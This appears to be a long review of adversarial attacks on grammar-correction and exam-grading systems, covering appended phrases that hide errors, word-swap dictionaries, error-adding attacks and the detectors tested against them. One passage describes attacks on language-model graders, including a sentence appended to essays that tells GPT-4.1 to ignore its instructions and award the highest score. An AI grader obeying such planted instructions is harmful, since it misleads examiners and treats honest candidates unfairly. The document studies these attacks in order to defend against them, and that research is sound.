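Somebody selling a phrase may have to search for it on a different system from the one the examiner uses. Raina and colleagues therefore took a nine-word phrase found on Gramformer and tested it on GECToR, an edit-tagging system. They used the version that evades a detector because it had been the most effective on Gramformer. For comparison, they also searched for a phrase directly on GECToR.

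| Zero-edit fraction of GECToR | FCE | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Phrase found on Gramformer | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Phrase found on GECToR | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The transferred phrase raised the share of sentences with perfect scores by five or six percentage points, a relative increase of 11% to 15%. On FCE, that means about 160 more perfect scores among 2,720 sentences. The increase was between half and two-thirds as large as that from a phrase made for GECToR, a good result for an attacker who has never used the target system.

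GECToR was also harder to attack directly. Nine words chosen for it raised the zero-edit fraction by 20% to 25%, while four words had raised Gramformer's by almost 40% on one test set and over 100% on the others. The comparison doesn't include a random nine-word phrase. If any extra words after a full stop made GECToR leave slightly more sentences unedited, part of the apparent transfer would not depend on the words the search had found.

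Raina and colleagues tested only two systems, too few to support their conclusion that "all GEC systems have a worrying susceptibility" to even the simplest attack. Both are small English correctors built on the Transformer, the standard neural network design for text. Gramformer has 223 million parameters and GECToR has 123 million, while their paper mentions correctors with up to 11 billion. The researchers didn't test a rule-based system, a large corrector or a prompted language model.

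The speaking-test study gives another reason for caution, because phrases made for one type of grader had much less effect on another type. Raina, Gales and Knill tested both a neural grader and an older type of grader that scores features designed by experts. The six words that raised the neural grader's average by 0.84 raised the older grader's by only 0.14, from 3.88 to 4.02. A phrase made for the older grader raised its scores by 0.39 but the neural grader's by only 0.05. A phrase made for the older grader carried over much better to a neural network that used the same expert features, raising its average by 0.53.

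The 2022 results show that a phrase that hides errors from one neural corrector can also work on another that produces its corrections in quite a different way, so an examiner can't rely on keeping the choice of system secret.

### Replacing words from a dictionary

In a separate paper from August 2022, Raina and Gales changed words inside the learner's sentence instead of appending a phrase. Their candidate memorises a list of replacements and uses each one wherever the original word would occur. To build the list, Raina and Gales took the most frequent words of each part of speech in FCE training sentences that contained errors. For each word, they searched the vocabulary for the replacement of the same part of speech that led Gramformer to make the fewest edits.

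For most function words, the search found no better substitute, so words such as "and" and "my" stayed unchanged. Nouns, adjectives and adverbs gave stranger results. The table shows results for some of these swaps on the FCE test sentences that contained the original word. The figures also include the swaps for more frequent words of the same class.

| Word | Replacement | Sentences | Average edits before | Average edits after |
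|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | panama | 107 | 2.159 | 1.972 |
| life | metamorphosis | 85 | 1.953 | 1.824 |
| good | cavernous | 58 | 2.069 | 1.948 |
| school | trifecta | 15 | 1.867 | 1.200 |
| other | extraterrestrial | 60 | 2.100 | 2.300 |
| very | stylistically | 181 | 2.061 | 2.122 |

The last two replacements had reduced edits in the training sentences but increased them in the test sentences. Raina and Gales kept only the replacements that succeeded on the FCE test set, which makes the dictionary look better on FCE than it would on new text. The fair test is therefore on the other two sets. The final dictionary covered six nouns, four adjectives, two adverbs and three gendered pronouns. (They give the total as 14, although these numbers add up to 15.)

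In the BEA-2019 sentences that contained a word from the dictionary, the average number of edits fell by 5.7%, from 2.665 to 2.512. In the CoNLL-2014 sentences that contained one, it fell by 4.6%, from 2.554 to 2.437. That is about one fewer edit for every seven or eight of these sentences. The reduction over a whole exam would be smaller, because the dictionary doesn't change the other sentences. On FCE, replacing all seven of the nouns tested lowered the average over the full test set by only 1.3%, compared with about 29% for the four-word phrase.

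A poster by Raina and Gales illustrates the dictionary by turning "He had a good time" into "She had a cavernous panama". The new sentence is grammatical, which is all that an edit count measures. But swaps like this would lose the candidate many marks for content, vocabulary and coherence, all of which the large operational tests assess.

It is also unclear how much the dictionary conceals errors, if at all. A concealment attack has to leave the errors in place, but replacing a word can remove the reason for a correction. For instance, a system might change "in that time" to "at that time" but have no reason to make the same change in "in that panama". Raina and Gales counted edits without checking whether the original errors were still there, so some of the small reduction they found may come from word swaps that removed errors.

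### Pronouns and gender bias

The swap from "he" to "she" in the poster's example came from a separate experiment. Raina and Gales replaced "he", "him", "his" and "Mr" with "she", "her", "her" and "Mrs", and then did the reverse in sentences with female words. The changes in average edits appear to show a bias in favour of text about women:

| Swap | FCE | BEA-2019 | CoNLL-2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
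| Male to female | −7.2% | −2.8% | −0.5% |
| Female to male | +64.3% | +15.3% | +14.8% |

On FCE, the 7.2% fall is a difference of only six edits across 40 sentences, which one or two unusual sentences could account for. The 64.3% rise is a difference of about 40 edits across 110 sentences, from 62 to 102. The percentage is large partly because the sentences with female words needed few edits to begin with, an average of 0.56 each, compared with 2.10 for those with male words.

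The female-to-male swap also has a flaw that could produce such a rise without any bias. English uses "her" as both an object and a possessive, but the dictionary always changes it to "his". "Her letter" correctly becomes "his letter", but "I met her" becomes "I met his", a new error that a good system should correct. The male-to-female swap rarely causes this problem, because "him" and "his" can both normally be replaced by "her". Raina and Gales don't separate the edits that repair such errors from the rest, so the 64.3% can't be used to measure gender bias.

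Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) avoided this problem in a later study, *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, by using part-of-speech labels to tell the two kinds of "her" apart. They also swapped first names and nouns such as "actor" and "actress", and checked the sentences by hand. After the swaps, F0.5 on 556 BEA-2019 development sentences fell by 0.27 points for GECToR and 0.96 for EditScorer, a system that ranks possible edits, and rose by 0.18 for a BART system.

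These differences are small, but they don't rule out the bias that Raina and Gales described. Lund and colleagues swapped male and female words in both directions within the same set, so opposite effects could cancel out. F0.5 can also stay the same while the number of edits changes. The result still makes it unlikely that gendered words had a large effect on overall accuracy in these three systems.

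They found a much larger effect for the singular "they". In 195 sentences where they replaced "he" or "she" with "they", F0.5 fell by 9.5 points for GECToR, 6.2 for BART and 6.4 for EditScorer. Typical faults were changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists" and replacing "their" with "his". The swap would not help a cheating candidate, because it attracts extra edits, but the systems would penalise honest writers who correctly use "they" for one person.

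Lund and colleagues traced the problem to training data in which "they" is nearly always plural. A version of GECToR with further training on two million ordinary sentences had a gap of 5.9 points. When the researchers repeated that training with 50,000 singular "they" sentences added, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, and accuracy on the full development set hardly changed. Adding sentences with swapped male and female words made no clear difference to the male-female gap, which was already under one point.

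### Evidence from language models

As of December 2026, no study seems to have repeated the appended-phrase attack on a large language model used for grammar correction. The closest experiments are on language models that score text.

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) ran the same kind of greedy search on FlanT5-xl, a three-billion-parameter model, while it rated summaries and chatbot replies. Four added words raised its average rating of overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies. The phrases also worked well on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 when those models judged whether a reply continued the conversation, but less reliably when they rated summaries. On GPT-3.5, shorter phrases worked better than longer ones, perhaps because the longer ones fitted FlanT5-xl too closely.

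The same kind of attack was much less effective when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of rating one. It raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. An edit count is more like a rating, the more vulnerable setup, because it scores each text on its own. But raising one score is easier than stopping a model from making several separate corrections, so these results don't show how well a language-model corrector would resist.

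An attacker may not need a search if the model follows instructions. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the end of each of 100 Estonian school essays, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award the highest score. This raised the scores from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least two points, and one gained 16. The grading prompt had no protection against such instructions. Karjus and colleagues expect that adding protection or having a person check the essays would help.

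*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tests attacks on ten language models, including GPT-4, and one of the tasks it covers is correcting the grammar of JFLEG sentences. The attacks try to make the model do a different task, such as detecting spam, instead of correcting the text. This would hurt a candidate, because replacing a whole sentence with the word "spam" counts as many edits. A candidate would want an instruction to return the text unchanged, which the benchmark doesn't include.

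## Detecting text that has been altered to hide errors

An examiner can defend against attack phrases by retraining the corrector or by screening the texts that go into it. For systems already in use, Raina and colleagues prefer screening because it requires no retraining. Each of their detectors gives a text x a score D(x) and flags the text if the score is above a threshold β.

### Why spelling and grammar checks fail

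Some attacks on language systems misspell words, and an ordinary spelling checker can catch them. In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) doubt that anyone would use such attacks in practice, because they are easy to detect.

Unlike other text, learner writing is full of misspellings and grammatical errors even when it hasn't been altered, and a concealment attack doesn't need to add more. The attack word "ink" is spelled correctly, and the grammar corrector usually leaves it unchanged. A check that counted errors would flag weak but honest writers and miss a cheat who spells well. A check for suspiciously few errors would flag the best writers.

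### Three detectors tested on a grammar corrector

In their 2022 study, Raina and colleagues tried to distinguish the original FCE test sentences from the same sentences with an attack phrase added after the full stop. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed cheat, so they set each detector's threshold to give the best F0.5, calculated here from flagged sentences instead of edits. Half of the sentences were altered, so flagging every sentence would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F0.5 of 0.56, which a useful detector has to beat.

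Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) introduced **frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS)** in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They noticed that attacks on sentiment classifiers tend to replace common words with rare ones. One attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which switched the classifier's output from positive to negative. FGWS replaces each rare word with its most common synonym or near-synonym and runs the classifier again. A large change in the output suggests an attack. In this example, FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and the output returned to positive. The method reached an F1 of up to 91.4% on film reviews.

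For grammar correction, Raina and colleagues compare edit counts:

D_FGWS(x) = (S(x) − S(x*)) / T

S is the number of edits, x* is the text after the swaps, and T is the number of words in the original. This detector had little success. One reason the paper gives is that the detector gets its word frequencies from learner texts, which contain misspellings. The other is that it suits attacks that replace words, while an appended phrase has no original words to restore.

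The formula may also be part of the problem. If the swaps disable an attack, the corrector finds more errors, so S(x*) is larger than S(x) and the score is negative. The detector flags high scores, so with the formula as printed it would tend to miss altered texts. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers calculated the score this way, their result is weak evidence against the method.

**Perplexity** measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The score is the average over its words:

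D_p(x) = −(1/T) × log p_LM(x)

Strictly, this score is the logarithm of perplexity, but it ranks texts in the same order as perplexity does. Raina and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A stray "ink" should be improbable and raise the score, and the detector had some success. But a wrong preposition or a misspelling is improbable too, so many unaltered sentences already have high scores. Averaging weakens the signal further, because one odd word changes the score less in a long sentence.

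**Confidence** is the probability that the corrector assigns to its own output ŷ, averaged over the L tokens of that output:

D_pc(x) = (1/L) × log p(ŷ | x)

The confidence score is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means more confidence. The best detector Raina and colleagues tried flagged text for which the corrector's confidence was unusually high. They had expected attacks to lower its confidence because the altered text would be unfamiliar, but a detector that flagged low confidence had no success.

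They attribute this to the corrector's strong bias towards copying. The corrector has few likely alternatives to an obscure word, so it copies the word with a probability close to 1. Suppose it writes ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 each and one doubtful correction with a probability of 0.5. The score is −0.078. If it then copies an attack word and a full stop, each with a probability of 0.999, the score rises to −0.065.

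This detection method may wrongly flag good writing. With the same invented figures, a flawless ten-token sentence copied with a probability of 0.99 per token scores −0.010, so it looks more suspicious than the attack. Raina and colleagues don't report whether the false alarms fell mainly on good writers, which an exam board would need to know.

### Phrases chosen to pass a detector

A seller who knows about the detector can search for a phrase that gets past it. Raina and colleagues repeated their word-by-word search once for the confidence detector and once for the perplexity detector, accepting a word only if it kept the average score below the threshold.

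When the phrases had to avoid the confidence detector, the share of FCE sentences that Gramformer left unchanged levelled off at about 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the unrestricted phrase. The share was probably about 0.40 before any attack, judging by the reported rise of almost 40%, so avoiding the detector reduced the attacker's gain by more than a third. The researchers nevertheless call the new phrases only slightly less effective.

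With the perplexity detector, the attack became stronger on all three test sets. A greedy search can produce this odd result because it never replaces a word once it has added it. Suppose word A alone lowers the average to 1.2 edits per sentence and word B lowers it to 1.3. The search keeps A and skips every phrase that starts with B, even if the best two-word phrase starting with A reaches 1.1 and the best starting with B reaches 1.0. If a perplexity limit rules out A, the search starts with B instead and finds the better phrase. A search that kept several candidate phrases at each step would be less likely to miss it.

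Another possible explanation is that the search minimises average edits on the training sentences, whereas the published comparison uses the fraction of test sentences that receive no edits. The more natural phrase could therefore score better in that comparison without averaging fewer edits on the training sentences.

Despite these results, the detectors may still be of some use against a careful attacker, because a phrase that passes on average can push many individual sentences over the threshold. Raina and colleagues don't report how many sentences the detectors would still have caught, or whether a phrase chosen to pass one detector would also pass the other.

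In their earlier study of a speaking test, Raina and colleagues found that the attack was weaker when it had to pass a detector. An unrestricted phrase raised the average score from 3.49 to 4.33, but one that passed a perplexity detector raised it only to 4.22.

### Detectors from speaking tests and text classifiers

The best detector in the speaking-test study compared the neural grader under attack with the older, feature-based grader. It flagged a candidate if the neural grader's score was much higher after adjusting for the usual difference between the two. This reached an F0.5 of 0.8. A phrase that passed this detector still raised the average score to 4.15. A detector of off-topic answers did worst, since six stray words hardly change the topic of a 79-word answer.

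An examiner could similarly compare edit counts from two correctors, though nobody seems to have tested this. It would probably work less well with Gramformer and GECToR, because a phrase made for Gramformer also partly works on GECToR, which would narrow the gap between their counts. A rule-based grammar checker might be better for the comparison than a second neural corrector.

Raina and Gales look inside the model instead. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and most of the information that the model needs lies along a few directions in that space. An attack has to change the text's position along these directions to alter the output, but it also leaves traces, or residue, along others that the model hardly uses. A simple linear classifier can learn to recognise them:

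P(attack | x) = σ(W × F(x) + b)

F(x) is the encoder's output, W and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. The detector has just 769 parameters.

| Task | Residue (F1) | FGWS (F1) | Perplexity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| News topics | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
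| Speaking test | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Half of the texts were attacks, so flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67. Perplexity was therefore almost useless in these tests. The speaking test is the closest case to grammar correction, because the speakers were learners and the attack was an appended three-word phrase. However, the classifier was trained on examples of the same attack it had to detect, so its 0.99 may partly come from recognizing those three words. In a fairer test on tweets, a detector trained on word swaps scored 0.81 on appended phrases.

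Attacks that evaded the residue detector were also less effective. A phrase that passed it raised speaking scores by 0.23 instead of 0.51, and on film reviews the share of correct classifications that an attack could overturn fell from 70% to 19%. These results make the detector promising for grammar correction, but nobody seems to have tried it on a corrector, and it must be trained on examples of attacks.

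In their 2024 study of language models as judges, Raina and colleagues again used perplexity to detect altered text, this time with Mistral-7B, which is larger and newer than GPT-2. The best result was for a four-word phrase added to chatbot replies, with a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 85.1%. For a two-word phrase added to summaries, precision was only 53.9%, at a recall of 98.8%. Since half of the texts were genuine, these figures imply that the detector flagged about 23% of genuine replies and 84% of genuine summaries. The researchers also rejected defences that paraphrase the text before judging it, because paraphrasing changes the qualities being judged. This objection is decisive for a grammar test, because a paraphrase could remove the learner's errors.

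### When few candidates cheat

All these detection scores come from tests with equal numbers of altered and genuine texts. In a real exam, most candidates are presumably honest, so a much larger share of flagged texts would be genuine than in these tests.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of altered texts and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. These rates are invented but realistic. When Mozes and colleagues set FGWS to allow false alarms on up to 10% of genuine validation texts, it caught between 57% and 92% of attacks on their strongest classifier. The table compares a balanced test with an exam in which 1% of candidates cheat, which is also an invented rate.

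| | Balanced test | Exam with 1% cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Altered texts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Genuine texts | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Altered texts flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Genuine texts flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 88.9% | 7.5% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the exam it wrongly flags more than 12 honest candidates for every cheat it catches. For nine in ten flags to be right while it still catches 80% of the cheats, it could wrongly flag only about one honest candidate in 1,100. An examiner would need a much stricter threshold than the one that gives the best F0.5 on a balanced set, and would therefore catch fewer cheats.

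Combining evidence from a whole exam should help, because a candidate who uses the phrase gains most by adding it to every sentence. If the rates above applied to single sentences, a cheat who wrote 20 of them would get about 16 flags and an honest candidate about two. Requiring at least ten flags would catch nearly every cheat and, if the false alarms were independent, accuse fewer than one honest candidate in 100,000. But a writer whose style triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more, so the true rate of false accusations could be far higher. Measuring it would require complete exam scripts.

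Examiners could also read each flagged script instead of treating the flag as proof. In the example, they would read 1,070 of the 10,000 scripts, and a reader would probably notice "ink" after every sentence.

### Simpler checks

A program could detect a fixed phrase by counting how many of a candidate's sentences are followed by the same words. None of the three detectors tested on Gramformer uses this repetition. Few genuine essays would contain "ink" as a separate sentence 20 times, whatever the writer's level. No study seems to have tested such a check on attacks against grammar correctors.

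The closest test is by Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*. Their detector learns how a language model represents honest essays and flags essays that differ too much. They simulated cheating by repeating whole sentences within an essay. The detector reached an F1 of 0.99 on American-style school-test essays from the public ASAP collection and 0.85 on essays from a commercial writing test. They attribute the lower score to fewer repeats in the commercial test essays. An attack phrase inserted after every sentence should be easier to detect, particularly with a program that counts exact matches.

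A seller could respond by supplying several phrases to use in turn, or candidates could save the phrase for sentences they felt unsure about. Candidates could also move the phrase within an answer. In the speaking test, the six-word phrase still raised the average score to 4.08 when placed at the beginning of an answer and 4.13 in the middle, so a check should look for repeated phrases anywhere in the text. Each of these changes makes the attack harder to memorise or reduces the gain.

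Correcting each sentence separately would prevent the full-stop attack instead of detecting it. Nobody would be accused, so it would not matter that cheating is rare. But learners often leave out full stops, which makes their text hard to split, and some errors can be seen only by reading the previous sentence. For example, "He goes home" may need a past tense if the story began in the past. To keep the context, an examiner could correct the text both as a whole and sentence by sentence, then look closely at scripts where splitting reveals many more errors, though this too is untested.

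Neither check would stop the dictionary attack by Raina and Gales, which replaces "life" with "metamorphosis" and "he" with "she". The attack changes words within the sentence and adds no repeated phrase. FGWS seems better suited to swaps like "metamorphosis" because it looks for rare words with common alternatives, but it would not flag "she", which is a common word.

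## Adding errors where a system is least certain

Error-adding attacks make a text worse, so they help an exam candidate only if the new errors also make the system miss the original ones. The published results include large drops in F0.5, but F0.5 alone doesn't show whether the system missed the new errors or stopped correcting the original ones.

### Finding the weak spots

Wang and Zheng believed in 2020 that they were the first to show that grammar correctors could be attacked in this way. Their method works on sequence-to-sequence systems and needs full access to the model. It starts from the probability that the system gives to each token it writes. The logarithm of that probability is the token's positional score:

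g(y_i) = log p(y_i | y_<i, x)

A score near zero means the system is almost certain of the token, and a lower score means it is less certain. Wang and Zheng expected the system to go wrong most easily where it was already uncertain.

Their example is a correct sentence about a man whose reaction "should give you an idea" of whether something "is or is not your business". They give the attacked version but not the probabilities, so the figures here are invented to match it:

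| Output token | Probability | Positional score |
|---|---|---|
| give | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| an | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| idea | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| not | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| your | 0.66 | −0.42 |

When generating training sentences, Wang and Zheng set the threshold at −0.2, a probability of about 0.82, and change at most six words. In this example, "give", "not" and "your" fall below the threshold.

The scores belong to the system's output, but an attacker can change only the input. The method therefore has to find the input word behind each doubtful output token, and it does so with the system's attention weights, which measure how much the decoder draws on each input token as it writes:

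α_ij = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i is a vector for output token i, k_j is a vector for input token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The method picks the input word with the largest weight. This choice is easy in the example because the system copies the sentence, so "give" in the output lines up with "give" in the input. The choice is less clear when the system adds a word. If a system changed "go school" to "goes to school" and was unsure about "to", the attack would change whichever input word had the largest weight, perhaps "school".

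Next, the method replaces each chosen word with a plausible mistake, which it finds by using corrections from a corpus of learner writing in reverse. If a teacher once corrected "gave" to "give", then "gave" is a possible replacement for "give". The part of speech must match, so that a mistake with the noun "change" doesn't replace the verb. If there are several possible mistakes, the method chooses one at random, favouring those that learners made in similar sentences. Each mistake's chance of being chosen is proportional to a weight based on this similarity, with a minimum weight of 0.1.

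If the list has no entry for a word, the method falls back on rules:

- It switches nouns between singular and plural.
- It changes the tense or number of verbs.
- It turns adjectives into adverbs and adverbs into adjectives, or replaces either with a synonym.
- It deletes punctuation.
- It deletes other rare words or replaces them with a marker for an unknown word.
- It leaves numbers and names alone.

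In the attacked sentence, the words after "the man's reaction" are "should gave you an idea", and the ending becomes "is or isn't their business". Wang and Zheng count an attack as successful if the system's output differs from the original sentence. They report that up to 100% of sentences can be attacked successfully.

However, only one of the three changes in the example introduces an error. "Should gave" is wrong, but "isn't" is an ordinary contraction, and "their business" is grammatical. A perfect corrector would change "gave" to "give" and leave the rest alone, because nothing in the sentence shows that the writer meant "your". Its output would still differ from the original, so the attack would count as a success.

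### What the added errors cost in 2020

For their tests on CoNLL-2014, Wang and Zheng set the threshold to zero, so every word qualified, and attacked either the lowest-scoring word or the three lowest-scoring words. Because the choice of mistake is partly random, they averaged the results of ten attacks. They tested a plain Transformer, two versions of it with extra training on 1.2 million artificial examples, and the copying model, a stronger system that Zhao and colleagues released in 2019.

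| System | F0.5 before | Drop, one error | Drop, three errors | Corrected, one error | Corrected, three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 49.1 | 12.8 | 24.2 | 18.9% | 18.8% |
| With random noise | 53.3 | 17.0 | 28.6 | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| With machine-written errors | 53.6 | 16.4 | 27.9 | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Copying model | 59.5 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 16.7% | 19.5% |

All four systems left at least four-fifths of the added errors uncorrected. They scored between 49 and 60 on a benchmark where later systems do much better, so the results are not direct evidence about current models.

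Training on text with random noise made the Transformer better on ordinary text but worse at correcting the added errors. The noise consisted of inserted, deleted, replaced and shuffled words, and one noisy version of the example sentence reads "give you an as idea to whether". Wang and Zheng suggest that training on scrambled text has little to do with grammar and may harm robustness. The copying model also trained on 30 million sentences with this kind of noise.

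The study has no control attack that puts the same kinds of error in random places. Some of the drop would presumably occur wherever the errors went, because any uncorrected error makes the output worse. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from targeting the places where the system is least certain.

### Differences between parts of speech

Wang and Zheng also report the share of added errors that each system corrected in six word classes:

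| Word class | Transformer, one error | Transformer, three errors | Copying model, one error | Copying model, three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 19.8% | 22.8% | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| Verbs | 23.8% | 22.7% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Adjectives | 13.8% | 16.6% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Adverbs | 14.9% | 11.8% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Prepositions | 20.8% | 11.2% | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Pronouns | 24.5% | 14.3% | 26.4% | 19.9% |

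Both systems did badly on adjectives and adverbs. Wang and Zheng think this is because the right adjective or adverb depends heavily on context. Their rules may also explain the result, because adjectives and adverbs are the only classes that can be replaced with synonyms. If the attack changes "a big house" to "a large house", a good system leaves "large" alone, but Wang and Zheng count this as a failure. Nouns have a similar problem, since "I read the book" and "I read the books" are both correct.

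Wang and Zheng also describe preposition errors as hard to correct, even for native speakers. That fits the Transformer's rate of 11.2% with three errors, but not its 20.8% with one, which is slightly better than its rate for nouns. Wang and Zheng don't report how many errors each rate is based on, but the rates for prepositions and pronouns change so much between the two tests that some may rest on small numbers of errors.

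### Four attacks from 2023

Three years later, Tang and colleagues extended the method to edit-tagging systems such as GECToR. These are simpler to attack because they give each input token one label, so the label's probability applies directly to an input word and attention weights aren't needed. For both kinds of system, Tang and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with the mean probability and targeted words that fell below it. If the mean is taken within each sentence, nearly every sentence has a target, even one where the system's lowest probability is 0.95.

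They then made four kinds of change.

The first, which they call "mapping and rules", follows Wang and Zheng and produces errors like those learners make. It turned "Nothing is absolute right or wrong" into "Nothing is absolute right than wrong".

The second and third replace the target word with a synonym or an antonym from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Both use NLPAug, an open-source program for altering text.

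The fourth, back-translation, adds errors without looking for weak spots. It uses a second model trained to turn correct sentences into faulty ones. Such a model normally adds too few errors to make correction difficult, so Tang and colleagues apply a random penalty of up to 6 to each candidate's score as the model generates text. The scores are logarithms, so a penalty of 6 can drop a candidate below one that is about 400 times less likely.

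The results for one system show how much the kinds of change differ. This is a Transformer from 2019, tested on CoNLL-2014:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9 | 43.9 | 61.8 |
| Learner-like errors | 36.5 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Synonyms | 24.1 | 33.1 | 25.5 |
| Antonyms | 42.9 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| Back-translation | 33.0 | 48.9 | 35.3 |
| "Vector-based" | 26.5 | 36.0 | 28.0 |

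Tang and colleagues don't explain the last label, and its figures don't match those for any of the four attacks. Judging by the name, it may refer to choosing synonyms by comparing numerical representations of words, but that is a guess. The average F0.5 they report for this system, 34.9, is the mean of the scores for the other four attacks.

### When the new word is not an error

Synonyms did the most damage, although a synonym is not always an error. One published example starts with a learner's sentence, "To the whole society, it is a duty." The attack changes it to "To the whole guild, it is a obligation." The reference correction is "For the whole society, it is a duty."

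A good corrector would write "For the whole guild, it is an obligation." This is grammatical and fixes both the learner's preposition and the new mistake with "a". But "guild" and "obligation" would still lower the corrector's score, because they differ from the original "society" and "duty", even though nothing in the input shows that those words were replaced.

WordNet lists words under several meanings, and the attack doesn't always pick the right one. "I could understand the feeling of the carrier" comes from a set of essays about genetic testing, where a carrier is presumably a person with a certain gene. The attack changed it to "I could understand the finger of the carrier wave". A corrector might detect an error in this sentence, but it would probably not produce the reference, "I can understand the feelings of the carrier."

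Only one of the three antonym examples contains an antonym. In that example, "A good law should be clear and easy to enforce" became "A evil law should be ill defined and easy to execute". The new sentence is grammatical apart from the article, and changing "evil" back to "good" would reverse what the writer appears to say. In the second example, the learner's sentence "For every action there is always pros and cons" became "For every decision, there are always pros and cons", which is exactly the reference. The third attacked sentence also matches its reference, apart from a capital letter. Either Tang and colleagues printed the wrong sentences or their antonym attack sometimes supplied corrected text. The second possibility would help explain why antonyms were the mildest of the four attacks.

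Back-translation can improve a sentence too. It changed "Genetic risk does carry its consequences" to "Genetic risks do carry consequences". The official reference, "Genetic does carry consequences", is worse than the attacked version.

The learner-like errors are the most convincing of the four. All three published examples contain real mistakes, such as "However within some seldom diseases" and "Privicy protection belong to one's human rights". The drop from 61.8 to 36.7 is therefore more relevant to grammar correction than the larger drop for synonyms.

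### How the scorer counts an added error

Even for real errors, the size of the drop depends on what the scorer compares. The two methods already described use either the original sentence or the attacked one with reference edits realigned to include the new errors. A scorer could also mix the two by extracting the system's edits from the attacked sentence and comparing them with the old reference edits.

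In "Nothing is absolute right than wrong", the original error is "absolute", which should be "absolutely", and the added error is "than", which should be "or".

| System's output | Compared with original | Realigned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolutely right or wrong | 1 TP | 2 TP | 1 TP, 1 FP |
| absolutely right than wrong | 1 TP, 1 FP | 1 TP, 1 FN | 1 TP |
| absolute right or wrong | 1 FN | 1 TP, 1 FN | 1 FP, 1 FN |

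Mixed scoring would be a mistake, because it penalises the perfect answer and gives full marks to output that misses the new error. Realigned scoring is fair, but it gives the same result whether the system misses the new error or an old one. Only a comparison with the original distinguishes these cases, because missing a new error lowers precision and missing an old one lowers recall.

Neither study states which method it used, but Wang and Zheng report how many of the added errors each system corrected, which gives a good clue. The table below shows what F0.5 should be under each method if nothing else about a system's behaviour changed. The calculation assumes that each sentence has 2.6 reference edits, the average for the CoNLL-2014 sentences in *RobustGEC*, and that a system leaves an added error alone if it can't correct it.

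| System and attack | Reported F0.5 | Compared with original | Realigned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one error | 36.3 | 37.0 | 49.8 | 45.6 |
| Transformer, three errors | 24.9 | 24.7 | 50.7 | 40.0 |
| Copying model, one error | 43.4 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| Copying model, three errors | 31.7 | 27.9 | 57.7 | 46.7 |

The comparison with the original fits the reported scores well, particularly for the Transformer, while realigned scoring hardly fits them. Even if the Transformer had made a wrong edit at every added error it failed to correct, realigned scoring would have given an F0.5 of about 39 with one added error and 31 with three, both higher than reported. Mixed scoring could produce the reported scores, but only if the Transformer made wrong edits at about 80% of the added errors it left uncorrected, which seems unlikely for a system that copies most of its input.

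The M² scorer, which both studies used for CoNLL-2014, is also a practical reason to expect this result. It reads the original sentences from the same file as the reference edits, so it compares the output with those sentences unless researchers rewrite the file.

The back-translation results of Tang and colleagues support the same conclusion. The Transformer's precision fell by half, but its recall rose from 43.9 to 48.9, which would be unlikely if the attack had only made the text harder to correct. The rise could be because the scorer used the original sentences and the back-translation model had already made some of the reference corrections, as it did when it deleted "its" from the sentence about genetic risk. The corrector would then get credit for edits it never made. The other six systems had recalls between 35.6 and 47.2 on the original text, and after back-translation all seven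 were between 48 and 52. Because the systems are so different, their similar recalls suggest that much of the recall came from the attacked text they all received.

If this reading is right, correct repairs did not count as false positives, but every added error that survived did. Many of the "wrong edits" behind the Transformer's precision of 36.5 would then be the attacker's changes, which the system had left in place, so the score doesn't show that nearly two-thirds of the system's own edits were bad. This is a reasonable way to penalise a missed verb error, since the reader still sees it, but not "guild" and "obligation". Even the best possible correction of the synonym example would get one true positive and at least two false positives, a precision of no more than 33%.

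It would also explain why the second and third errors added in the 2020 attacks lowered the score less than the first, since each further false positive lowers precision by less once precision is low. The first error lowered the Transformer's F0.5 by 12.8 points, and the next two together lowered it by only another 11.4, although the system corrected the same share of the added errors.

On BEA-2019, this Transformer's F0.5 fell from 64.2 to 9.9 under learner-like errors, but the two scores appear to come from different texts. Tang and colleagues took the scores for unaltered text from the private test set, whereas they seem to have attacked the public development set, whose 4,384 sentences they list as their evaluation data.

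### Do added errors hide old ones?

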